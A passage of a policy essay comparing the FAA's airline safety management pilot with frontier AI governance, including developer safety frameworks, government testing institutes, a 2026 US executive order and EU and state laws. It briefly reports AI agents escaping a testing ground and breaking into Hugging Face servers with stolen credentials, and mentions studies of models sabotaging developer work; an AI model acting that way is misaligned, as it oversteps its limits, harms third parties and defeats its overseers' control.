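The closest match is the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI during its first year, from August 2025 to August 2026. Developers that signed the code worked to one published standard, sent their documents to a government office that had offered to help them comply, and knew when fines would begin. American and British arrangements resemble the Pilot Project less, because government staff mostly test a developer's models and don't have to judge how the developer manages risk.

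The Pilot Project gave airlines a common standard, a gap analysis, a series of levels, a government reviewer and comments on their drafts. From 2010, they also knew a mandate was coming. No AI arrangement has all these features.

### Frameworks that developers write for themselves

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if a model has them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first one in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within a year. The developer sets a threshold for a capability that could lead to severe harm, such as giving useful help to someone making a biological weapon, and tests its models for that capability during development. If a model may have reached the threshold, the developer adds safeguards, such as filters on the model's answers or stronger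 protection against theft of the model.

AI developers' voluntary safety frameworks resemble an airline's safety risk management, but the developers have no common standard. Airlines in the Pilot Project could work at their own pace but could not change the FAA's circular, whereas each AI developer sets its own thresholds and can rewrite them. In April 2025, OpenAI reserved the option to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped an earlier promise to hold back unilaterally if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time.

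In the same revision, Anthropic committed to publishing a risk report every three to six months. A risk report explains how a harm might happen, the test results, which safeguards are in place and how much risk remains. It is the closest equivalent in AI to an airline's written risk assessment. Anthropic had tried the idea in October 2025 with a report on whether its models might deliberately sabotage the company's work. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed that report and agreed that the risk was very low, though it disputed some of the reasoning.

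METR was judging an argument, as FAA inspectors had to do when they reviewed an SMS, but it did so at Anthropic's invitation and had no authority to demand changes.

### How far companies kept the Seoul commitments

The first attempt to spread such frameworks across the industry came at an international AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, where sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Four more joined later. Each company promised to define what level of risk it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. Each also promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

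METR counted 12 companies with published frameworks at the end of 2025, ten months after the deadline. That is 60 percent of the signatories. One of the 12, Elon Musk's xAI, had only a draft at the February deadline and published its finished framework in August.

Publishing a framework is also easier than following it. Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025 and published a safety report on it about three weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians later accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments, but Google said it was keeping them. The commitments include public transparency but no deadline for reporting on a new model, and no official was responsible for deciding who was right.

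The number of signatories is therefore about as informative as the number of airlines that had joined the Pilot Project but did not yet have a validated plan. The FAA, however, read the airlines' plans. The Seoul companies made their promises to governments, but no government set up a process to check their frameworks or comment on drafts.

### Government institutes test the models

Britain and the United States each have a government body that tests AI models before release. Britain's is the AI Security Institute, founded in 2023. The American body, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), was until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Both rely on developers to give them access.

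A developer typically gives the testers an early version of a model. The testers set it tasks in areas such as hacking and biology, try to get past its safeguards, and send the developer their findings. In late 2024, the two institutes jointly tested an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model before release and published the results. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that the American centre had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent that an attacker could have combined to take over a user's session. OpenAI said it had fixed them within one business day.

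By spring 2026, most of the leading American developers had agreed to such testing. *CAISI is becoming the frontier-model checkpoint* (2026) describes agreements made in May with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and earlier ones with OpenAI and Anthropic.

The American centre's mandate is mostly about what models can do. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, concentrating on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It also helps industry develop voluntary standards. It has no stated duty to examine how a developer decides that a risk is acceptable, who makes that decision, or whether anyone checks the safeguards afterwards. Its work is closer to inspecting an aircraft than to reviewing an airline's SMS.

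Some of its guidance could eventually fill part of this gap. NIST lists a draft, open for public comment until February 22, 2027, on how to measure "uplift", meaning how much an AI system improves what a person can do. It also lists key practices for handling incidents during model training or evaluation. Developers could compare their own practices with documents like these, much as airlines did in a gap analysis, but they don't have to, and nobody validates the result.

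The centre is also small, and its leadership is unstable. It receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. Its new director lost the job in April, within days of being hired. The replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been filling in. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House and answer to two presidential advisers. Critics told the Associated Press that the centre might soften its findings to suit the industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring it more influence and money.

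In June, the administration reportedly told the centre to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading models (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). The centre has still published its draft guidance and an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on June 16. But other developers can no longer learn from what it finds in American models, whereas airlines in the Pilot Project at least had InfoShare and the FAA's newsletter.

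### The American framework of June 2026

President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave federal agencies 60 days to design a more formal voluntary framework with developers. Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model it is developing is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, using classified tests of the model's cyber capabilities. The developer can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days and work with officials to choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who will get the model early.

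The order counts the 30 days back from a model's release to trusted partners, so the government may see the model well before the public does. Some summaries incorrectly describe the period as 30 days before public release.

The framework has a government reviewer and, in a sense, a common standard. But the standard is secret, and *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* points out that a developer must take part to learn whether its model is covered. Feedback is also uncertain, because under the order, agencies are to share their assessments "as appropriate".

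The order also covers much less than an SMS. Its tests concern cyber capabilities, and its section on frontier models does not mention biological weapons or loss of control over a model. It does not provide for anyone to review a developer's safety policy, reporting channels or decisions to accept risk.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, with no outside body to catch its mistakes. The FAA also held both roles in the Pilot Project, so this alone would not make the framework worse. But anyone could read the FAA's standard, and GAO could interview participants and publish what it found. The federation proposes that federally funded research centres act as independent assessors. One of its candidates is part of MITRE, which already manages the confidential airline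 data in ASIAS. The federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for choosing trusted partners, since the order contains none.

Outsiders know little about how the framework works in practice. Several technology companies reviewed a draft in Washington on August 4, and the White House had no plans to show it to anyone except companies that might take part, according to Forlini (2026) in *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. The administration finalised the framework that month. In September, it reached an agreement with the Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit that had sued for records, but then declined to hand over key documents, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports. It also remains unclear which models the framework covers, Conner (2026) writes in *The Many Open Questions*.

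The administration added another voluntary measure in September, after reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control. Trump asked the leading companies to join a safety pact and undertake "tremendous self-policing". ABC News reported that, as of early November, the administration had not explained how it would monitor whether the companies did so.

### Does it already work as licensing?

The order states that it does not authorise any mandatory licensing or preclearance of AI models. Around the same time, the White House denied in a social media post that it was overseeing AI models at all, and warned that such oversight would chill free speech and innovation. King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* quotes the post.

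Ten days after the order, on June 12, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's two most advanced models, Mythos and Fable. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the measure as a ban on foreigners using Fable, but the public also lost access as a result. On June 26, at the government's request, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners. On July 8, the broad release got what the news outlet Axios called a green light.

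The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues from these events that the framework is voluntary in name only. Conner wrote both this article and the later list of open questions, so they are not independent judgements. But people with quite different politics agree. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls the result a de facto involuntary system of preapproval, and Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls it the worst kind of licensing, because the government acted arbitrarily and after the model's release.

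An article in Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully create a permit system without an existing statute or a new one from Congress, and that courts would quickly stop any attempt. That may be right about a formal permit, but the Commerce Department did not need one to get Anthropic's models withdrawn, because it already had export controls. Two weeks after seeing what had happened to Anthropic, OpenAI complied with a mere request. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) notes that OpenAI also said it did not think this kind of process should become the long-term default.

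The critics are right that, in June, a developer could not count on releasing a leading model against the government's wishes. They are less convincing when they treat this as evidence about the framework, because the administration did not finish it until August. The June cases show how much pressure the government could apply without the framework. It is hard to tell whether the framework has since become a routine condition of release while its text is secret.

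Either way, it differs from the Pilot Project, because airlines that ignored the project kept flying and those that joined did not need the FAA's validation before opening a route. A true licensing system would also have published criteria and a way to appeal, and AI developers have neither.

The framework also lacks a clear path to a mandate. In *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) argues that the order lays the groundwork for a workable system but criticizes it for leaving that system optional. Members of Congress have introduced bills, including a Frontier Act and an AI Kill Switch Act, but Congress has not set a deadline for a rule like the one it set for airlines in 2010. Developers may have the opposite motive from airlines. The Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, expects them to take part "if only to forestall more invasive regulation later".

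### Rules that already have legal force

Elsewhere, binding law now covers what was purely voluntary practice. The European Union's AI Act applies to any developer that offers its models in the EU. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover the largest American developers.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
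| Main target | Models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ training operations | Developers using over 10²⁶ training operations, with the most duties for those earning over $500 million a year | Large developers, on similar terms to California |
| Who receives reports | The European Commission's AI Office | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
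| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 2 to 15 days under the code of practice, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
| Largest fine | €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

SB 53 makes frontier safety frameworks mandatory for large developers. Each must write, publish and follow one, and review it every year. The framework must explain how the developer sets thresholds for catastrophic risk, reduces that risk, uses outside assessors and governs this work internally. The developer must also publish a report when it releases a new frontier model, and regularly send the state a summary of its assessments of the risks from using models inside the company.

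SB 53 lets developers decide how much risk is acceptable, as Part 5 does for airlines. But the FAA had to accept each airline's SMS, while nobody in California has to approve a developer's framework or judge whether it is good enough. The state's attorney general can sue a developer for breaking its own published rules, which gives a cautious legal department a reason to promise little.

New York goes slightly further on paper. Its new office is supposed to assess large developers and publish a yearly report, so its staff may have to judge how well a company manages risk. The office will have no record to examine until the law takes effect.

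Both states regulate the company as well as its individual models. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) had recommended that laws cover large developers instead of particular models or uses. An SMS rule likewise applies to an airline, not to each type of aircraft it flies. Ball later worked at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, but the June 2026 order still starts from individual models.

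Reviewers have the most to do under the EU's law. Developers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how they can do this. A developer that signs its safety chapter agrees to identify and analyse risks, decide whether they are acceptable using criteria set in advance, apply safeguards and assign responsibility for each of these tasks within the company. The developer also gives the AI Office its safety framework and a report on each model. The office's staff need to judge the developer's reasoning as well as its test results.

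OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. A developer that doesn't sign must show by other means that it complies with the Act.

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, access models to evaluate them, and order developers to restrict or withdraw them. Before that, it depended partly on developers' goodwill. On June 1, about two months after Mythos was launched, the Commission confirmed an agreement with Anthropic for access to the model, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

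LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* points out that the Act defines a "serious incident" only for AI systems, meaning finished products, even though developers of the underlying models must report serious incidents too. A developer could therefore argue that a dangerous event during internal testing did not count as one.

### Why the European code comes closest

The table compares each voluntary arrangement with the Pilot Project. The entry for the European code describes the year before enforcement began.

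| Arrangement | Common standard | Gap analysis | Stages | Government reviewer | Feedback | Expected mandate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot Project | Published | Yes | Four levels | Reviews the SMS | On drafts and finished work | Clear from 2010 |
| Developers' own frameworks | None | No | No | None | Sometimes, from invited outsiders | Depends on the country or state |
| Seoul commitments | Broad promises | No | One deadline | None | No organised process | None set |
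| US and UK testing | Each institute's own tests | No | No | Tests models | Yes, on models | None set |
| US framework of 2026 | Classified | No | No | Tests models | "As appropriate" | Order disclaims one |
| EU code of practice | Published | No | No | Receives frameworks and model reports | Offered | Fines from August 2026 |

The Commission said that during the code's first year, the AI Office would treat signatories that did not immediately carry out every commitment as acting in good faith and help them find ways to comply. Full enforcement would follow in August 2026. The FAA also coached first and enforced later, but airlines never had as firm a date before 2015. Following the code is also a recognised way to show compliance with the law, a benefit the FAA refused to give its volunteers.

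But the year was only partly voluntary, because the Act's duties already applied to everyone it covered, whether or not they signed the code. In that respect, it was more like the three years airlines had to finish their systems after the FAA issued Part 5.

The code also does not require developers to compare their existing practices with it item by item or to pass through validated levels. A developer must have its framework ready within four weeks of notifying the Commission that a model meets the systemic-risk threshold, whereas airlines took about a year to produce a validated plan. Four weeks may be enough for the leading developers, which already had frameworks to adapt, but a company starting from nothing would probably produce a document first and working processes later.

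The larger gap is in review. The AI Office had a little over 125 staff in 2025 to cover all its work on AI policy, and it has no equivalent of the FAA's certificate management teams. There also appears to be no public record of each signatory's progress during the year or of the office's feedback on its framework.

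## Where does the comparison with frontier AI hold, and where does it fail?

AI developers can probably learn to manage risk by practising early, as airlines did. The comparison is weaker for regulators because frontier AI has few older rules to rely on and changes much faster than aviation. Developers also have stronger reasons than airlines to keep safety evidence from one another. Most of these differences favour a short voluntary phase with a legal deadline, and some would change how that phase works.

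### The argument for practising early

The case for copying the Pilot Project has three steps:

1. Companies and regulators learn safety management by doing it, even if they do it badly at first.
2. What they learn remains useful once the law requires it.
3. Frontier AI is enough like aviation for the same to happen there.

Many writers think AI governance can learn from aviation. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a literature review, describes authors who borrow from the regulation of nuclear power, aviation, medicines and finance. It calls this work quite optimistic that AI rules can build on proven frameworks. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) is more selective, recommending the broader principles of documentation, responsibility and independent validation while accepting that aviation's technical standards may not apply directly to AI. An SMS rests on much the same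 principles.

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) argues in detail that governments should first require AI developers to follow high-level principles, such as reducing risk to an acceptable level. Regulators would closely watch how each developer complied, urgently build up their own expertise, and write more specific rules as good practices emerged.

Schuett and colleagues would have developers practise under a legal duty from the start, as airlines did after 2015, rather than begin with a voluntary phase, because they assume that developers' incentives differ from the public interest. They also assume that officials can judge a company's safety practices much more easily than they can specify them.

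The FAA's experience supports this only in part. The agency wrote a broad rule and left the methods to airlines, but its inspectors found it hard to judge those methods. In the cases auditors sampled at American Airlines, inspectors accepted all 394 corrections the airline proposed. This doesn't refute the argument, since writing detailed rules might have been even harder, but inspectors needed more training even for the supposedly easier task of judging the airlines' methods.

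The voluntary phase gave airlines practice at running an SMS, which they later had to do, but FAA inspectors mostly practised coaching and later had to refuse poor work. In AI, developers have been writing safety frameworks since 2023, while government staff in Britain and the United States have mostly tested models. If a law later requires those officials to judge a company's risk management, most of their experience will be in a different job. A voluntary phase for AI would need to give them real risk assessments to review and some reason to reject the bad ones.

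### Fewer rules to fall back on

Airline passengers were already well protected when the Pilot Project began. Fatal accidents were very rare, and detailed rules on maintenance, training and operations applied throughout the trial. An airline could run its SMS badly for years and still have to follow those rules. Frontier AI has no comparable body of older rules, so a developer's own framework has often been one of the main protections. A long trial in AI would therefore leave the public more exposed than the FAA's did, which weakens the case for one.

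Regulators also know less about how AI might cause a disaster. The FAA could list 123 airline accidents that an SMS might have mitigated, and investigators had already identified their causes. Nobody could make a comparable list for frontier AI, although serious incidents have begun to accumulate. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a testing ground. The agents used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News.

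This difference is easy to exaggerate. The FAA explained in a 2016 fact sheet, *Key Federal Aviation Administration Safety Programs*, that it needed more data because there were few commercial accidents "and no common causes". Airlines with an SMS were also looking for problems that had not yet caused a crash, though they had a much better idea of where to look than AI developers do.

*Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) uses cars to explain why this matters for testing. Engineers know which physical factors determine the result of a crash, so they can expect a car that protects its occupants at 100 km/h to protect them at lower speeds too. Researchers have no similar theory of what makes an AI model fail. A model can pass a safety test and still behave dangerously in ordinary use, and nobody can reliably calculate how likely that is.

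*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) goes further and calls safe general-purpose AI an oxymoron. An airline flies people and cargo between airports, but a general-purpose model may do almost anything a user asks, and each new use brings its own hazards. The paper suggests that many safety-critical settings should use simpler systems that engineers can analyse properly. If that is right, some uses of AI need to be prohibited, and experience in managing their risks would be no substitute. But people already use general-purpose models widely, so there is still plenty of risk to manage.

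Poor knowledge of the hazards therefore strengthens the case for starting early, since regulators who don't yet know what to require can learn from developers' attempts. The FAA, for example, cut its framework for manufacturers from 143 elements to 49 after companies tried to use it. Poor knowledge also weakens the case for leaving the work voluntary, because a developer that doesn't take part may cause harm that nobody knew to expect.

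### Does AI need a number first?

Critics often contrast AI with aviation's precise standards. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) notes that a critical function such as flight control must have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failure per hour. Engineers can check conventional aircraft software against strict requirements because the same input produces the same result. The paper argues that AI regulation has neither a verifiable threshold nor a tool for measuring whether a system meets it.

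This is a fair objection to certifying an AI model the way regulators certify an aircraft, but it matters less for an SMS because Part 5 sets no numerical threshold. If airlines could build an SMS without one, AI developers can too.

The FAA told airlines to treat the existing regulatory minimums as their baseline. An AI inspector has much less to compare a developer's judgement with, and experts disagree even about what to test. According to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), the right measure is more contested for AI than for airworthiness.

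A voluntary phase for AI would need a few firm requirements of its own to make up for this. Schuett and colleagues considered how specific a rule could be for each of nine safety practices. They thought rules on what developers must report could already be quite specific, because officials know roughly what information they need, and rules on security could be moderately specific. They wanted rules on testing for dangerous capabilities to stay broad, because best practices did not exist yet. A regulator could follow this division by specifying at the outset what an incident report must contain, while letting developers try different tests for dangerous capabilities.

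A safety management system for AI would also have to start earlier in a product's life. Most of an airline's hazards arise when it operates aircraft that another company designed, whereas AI developers usually both design and run their systems. The Hugging Face break-in, for example, began in a test. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that outside reviewers should examine how a company uses its models internally, because a model can cause harm without reaching the public.

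This makes aircraft manufacturers a better comparison than airlines in some respects. They are also a less encouraging one, because none of the companies in the FAA's manufacturing trial had a complete safety management system when the trial ended.

### Inspectors, money and legal power

Each airline had an FAA team that knew the company. No AI developer has an equivalent, but this would be one of the easier gaps to close because Schuett and colleagues count only a handful of frontier developers, whereas the FAA had to oversee about 80 airlines. They suggest some regulators might work permanently in developers' offices.

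The FAA's experience at Southwest shows the danger of a regulator getting too close to an airline. Inspectors there doubted that their own managers would support them against the company. At American, a six-person team found problems that single inspectors had missed. An AI regulator could likewise base a small team at each developer and regularly send in people from elsewhere.

Brundage and colleagues would rely more on private auditors, partly so that governments would not have to supply all the expertise. The auditors would see confidential information, disclose their financial ties to developers, and observe a waiting period before moving to or from a job in the industry. The paper describes four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best current practice, and Brundage and colleagues want the most advanced developers to reach the second soon. The top two are not yet feasible. At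 the highest, an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company.

Frontier developers' resources also weaken the case for a voluntary phase. The Pilot Project probably helped small airlines most, and frontier developers have far more money and technical talent than Miami Air had. Schuett and colleagues expect frontier developers to cope with vague legal requirements for that reason, so the developers should also need less time to prepare.

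Legal power matters more than size. Many airlines joined the Pilot Project when they expected a mandate, while repair stations, which did not expect one, mostly stayed out. The European Union now has legal power over AI developers, but no US federal law has set a date for requiring them to have something like an SMS. Without such a date, developers could easily sign up for a voluntary US phase and do little of the work.

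### Seven years at AI's pace

The evaluator METR measures AI progress partly by "time horizon", which is how long a skilled human takes on tasks that a model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) estimates that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. That change took 20 months, less than a quarter of the time the FAA spent on the Pilot Project.

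The table applies METR's estimate to the periods in the airline case and to one from the European code of practice.

| Step | Time | Doublings | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU developer prepares its framework after notifying the Commission | 4 weeks | 0.3 | 1.2 times |
| Airline gets a plan validated, on average | 1 year | 3.3 | 10 times |
| Airlines build an SMS under Part 5 | 3 years | 10 | About 1,000 times |
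| FAA runs the Pilot Project | 7 years | 23 | About 10 million times |

The last row is not a forecast, because nobody knows how long the trend will continue. It multiplies 27 hours by ten million, which comes to more than 100,000 years of full-time work for one person. The one-year row is more useful. If the trend lasted that long, a model that can now do a 27-hour task could do a 270-hour one, or nearly seven working weeks. By contrast, an airline that spent a year on its plan was still flying much the same aircraft at the end.

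The argument doesn't depend on the exact doubling time. In the blog post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. The horizons were less certain, and one type of error could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. ErnestScribbler could not check whether METR had used more skilled people on the harder tasks, which could also affect the doubling time. But even if the horizons doubled only every four months, they would grow eightfold in a year.

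A model that can complete longer tasks is not necessarily more dangerous. It might be much better at software but no more useful to someone making a biological weapon. Still, a safeguard that relies on a person checking each answer may not suit a model that works unsupervised for days. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* calls an audit before release a moving target for this reason, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit can become misleading within days or weeks.

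The pace of AI development is the strongest reason not to copy the Pilot Project's timetable. It also makes the FAA's rulemaking look too slow, since the agency took more than four years to finalize its 2010 proposal with only minor changes. A regulator that needs to move quickly could put a broad duty into law and keep the technical detail in guidance, as the FAA did with its circular. It could then revise the guidance when the models changed, without amending the law.

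### Which skills would last?

An SMS inspector mainly judges how a company makes decisions, which changes more slowly than the technology. The risk category American Airlines chose for the broken evacuation slide kept the problem from reaching senior managers. An inspector who learned from that case to ask who accepted a risk and whether that person had enough authority could ask the same questions at an AI company several years later.

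Brundage and colleagues design their proposal around this difference in speed. Auditors would periodically examine in depth the matters that change slowly, such as governance and safety culture. A new release or a serious incident would trigger an extra review, and automated monitoring would track the parts that change constantly. Each audit would state the assumptions behind its findings, and the findings would lapse once those assumptions no longer held.

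But to judge a process, an inspector eventually has to understand its subject. To assess American Airlines' rating of missed tyre pressure checks as a very low risk, an inspector had to know what the wrong tyre pressure can do to an aircraft, and that knowledge stays useful for decades.

The AI equivalent goes out of date much sooner. Suppose a developer reports that its new model failed a hacking test and rates the risk as low. An inspector can easily confirm that the developer ran the test before release and that a senior manager accepted the rating, but will find it harder to tell whether the model was incapable of the task or the testers had given it poor tools and instructions. Schuett and colleagues call this the problem of elicitation, or drawing out everything a model can do. The best methods can differ from one model to the next, and the developer's own staff usually know them best.

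So perhaps half of an inspector's skill would last. The airline case offers little reassurance about even that half, since some FAA inspectors were still poor at judging explanations after years of contact with SMS, in an industry that had changed fairly little. People also leave. The management team of the FAA's Southwest office changed 16 times in about three years, and what those managers had learned about the airline was of little use to the office unless they had passed it on.

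This is more a reason to design a voluntary phase differently than a reason not to have one. A regulator could keep a file of past cases, including its own mistakes, and use them to teach new inspectors the questions that stay relevant as the technology changes. It would also have to hire or borrow people with current technical knowledge, and replace them as their knowledge goes out of date.

AI may help with some of this work. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to automate their procedures where they can, and suggest using AI to summarise material too sensitive to share directly. FAA inspectors did not consistently review Southwest's risk assessments. Software could check every one for missing analyses, but an official would still have to decide whether the airline's reasoning was good enough.

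### Do the companies compete on safety?

When the FAA announced its rule in January 2015, Nicholas Calio, the head of the trade association Airlines for America, told reporters that "Airlines are fierce competitors—everybody knows that—except on safety" (AIN, *FAA Releases Final Rule Requiring Airline Safety Systems*). Calio represented the airlines and had an interest in saying this, but their conduct partly supports his claim. Dozens of them pooled confidential safety data, and Delta planned to mentor the regional airlines that flew under its brand.

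Airlines have practical reasons to cooperate. They fly the same types of aircraft to the same airports, so they often face the same hazards. A crash at one airline can also frighten passengers away from flying with any of them. And an airline loses little competitive advantage by telling a rival about a confusing checklist.

AI developers have been more open than airlines about competitive pressure, for example when OpenAI and Anthropic loosened their safety frameworks. Much of the harm from a dangerous model could also fall on people who are not the developer's customers. These differences weaken the case for relying on voluntary practice, because a careful company may fall behind a careless one. They strengthen the case for a common deadline, which would put every developer it covers under the same obligation.

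### Evidence that helps rivals

Sharing safety data is also harder in AI because the evidence may help a competitor. In the autumn of 2026, METR examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) contains its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because confidential details might help other AI developers move faster.

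That decision may be responsible as well as commercial, because publishing faster research methods could speed up the whole field. Either way, other developers and the public cannot check the reasoning themselves. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's own findings depended on them, so readers at least know what kind of gap there is. METR also reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, which makes an outside check more valuable.

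Airlines shared safety data through an intermediary. By April 2016, according to the FAA fact sheet, the ASIAS database connected about 185 sources, and its voluntary data came from operators that represented 99 percent of US commercial airline operations. Removing names from the data worked partly because, with 45 airlines, it was hard to tell which one an incident involved. There are only a handful of frontier AI developers, so a description of an incident would often be enough to identify the company. An AI version would have to restrict access to the details more tightly and publish only general lessons.

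*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) lists incident reporting and sharing, emergency response, and cross-border warnings among the parts of AI governance that lag behind.

*Beyond Training* (2026) recommends that regulators separate incident reporting from liability and that an independent body investigate incidents. It draws both recommendations from aviation and credits them to the scholar Chatzipanagiotis. Aviation keeps airlines, the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board separate. The paper argues that without this separation, companies tend to suppress reports or regulators tend to politicise them.

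The Boeing door plug accident supports the second recommendation, since the safety board was free to criticise the FAA as well as the manufacturer. The first recommendation has a drawback, because people injured by an AI system may need the same reports to prove their case. A workable compromise might protect companies that report promptly from regulatory penalties but let the courts decide what victims can see.

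### The dismissals at OpenAI

Confidential reporting depends on employees believing that their employer won't punish them. The University of North Dakota article *What the AI industry could learn from airlines on safety* (2025) recommends aviation's anonymous, nonpunitive reporting as a model for AI and warns that people might hesitate to report problems without a guarantee of anonymity.

The airlines' own reporting programmes are stricter than this suggests. The Aviation Safety Action Program, for example, does not protect a pilot who broke a rule on purpose. The conditions for protection are fairly narrow, but everyone knows them in advance.

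A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 shows what can happen without such an arrangement. The company dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI said it dismissed them for a "breach of trust" after an investigation found that "they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out, but did not describe the violations in any detail.

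The researchers gave a different account in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups and in posts on X. Korbak wrote that the company's stated reason was the way he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable. According to the letter, he had taken care "to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them". He believed OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

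ABC News published both accounts, and outsiders don't have enough information to choose between them. Both could be partly true, because a researcher can break a confidentiality policy while pursuing a real safety concern. OpenAI also has good reason to protect some information, since details of a model's weaknesses could help an attacker.

The airline programmes would not have settled this case neatly, because they mostly cover employees who report events, often involving their own mistakes, whereas the argument at OpenAI was about what staff may share with outsiders. But the programmes give the FAA and the employee group a say alongside the employer. OpenAI itself investigated and decided whether the three had broken its policies, and METR was there by invitation.

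The researchers feared that the dismissals, and what the company said about them, had discouraged open disagreement over safety. Nobody has measured whether that happened, but it is plausible because pilots' fear of discipline had helped to shut down reporting programmes at four large airlines.

None of this shows that a voluntary phase would fail in AI, but it does mean that developers, regulators and employees should agree beforehand on whom staff may talk to, what they may share, and who decides when the company objects. When the Pilot Project began, a ten-year-old reporting programme already covered most of these questions.

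### Self-driving cars came first

Officials had already tried to apply aviation's lessons to automated vehicles. In 2016 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, was preparing a policy on them. The FAA fact sheet, dated April of that year, is on NHTSA's website. It describes SMS, voluntary reporting, ASIAS and the more cooperative approach to violations.

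The fact sheet also cites an 83 percent fall in the risk of death in US commercial air travel between 1998 and 2008, which the FAA attributes to joint work by government and industry, along with new aircraft, regulations and other activities. Most of that decade came before the Pilot Project, so the figure is weak evidence for the effect of SMS. A car regulator could easily have mistaken it for proof of what voluntary safety programmes achieve.

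In September 2016, NHTSA published its *Federal Automated Vehicles Policy*, which asked developers to send it a voluntary letter covering 15 safety topics. NHTSA had less oversight to back up these letters than the FAA had for an airline's implementation plan. The FAA had written in its fact sheet that an SMS does not replace regular oversight, inspection and audits, but American carmakers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA has no counterpart to the FAA's certificate management teams.

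Data sharing was easier to copy. In 2018, carmakers and NHTSA formed a partnership to pool safety data, with MITRE, which manages ASIAS, as the intermediary. But voluntary disclosure was not enough for crashes, and in June 2021 NHTSA ordered companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving systems.

It is unclear how much the FAA's advice influenced these decisions. But the self-driving car programme began with voluntary documents and no assigned inspectors, as did most frontier AI oversight. NHTSA took almost five years to make crash reporting compulsory. An AI regulator could require incident reports from the first day and still let developers experiment with the rest of their safety management.
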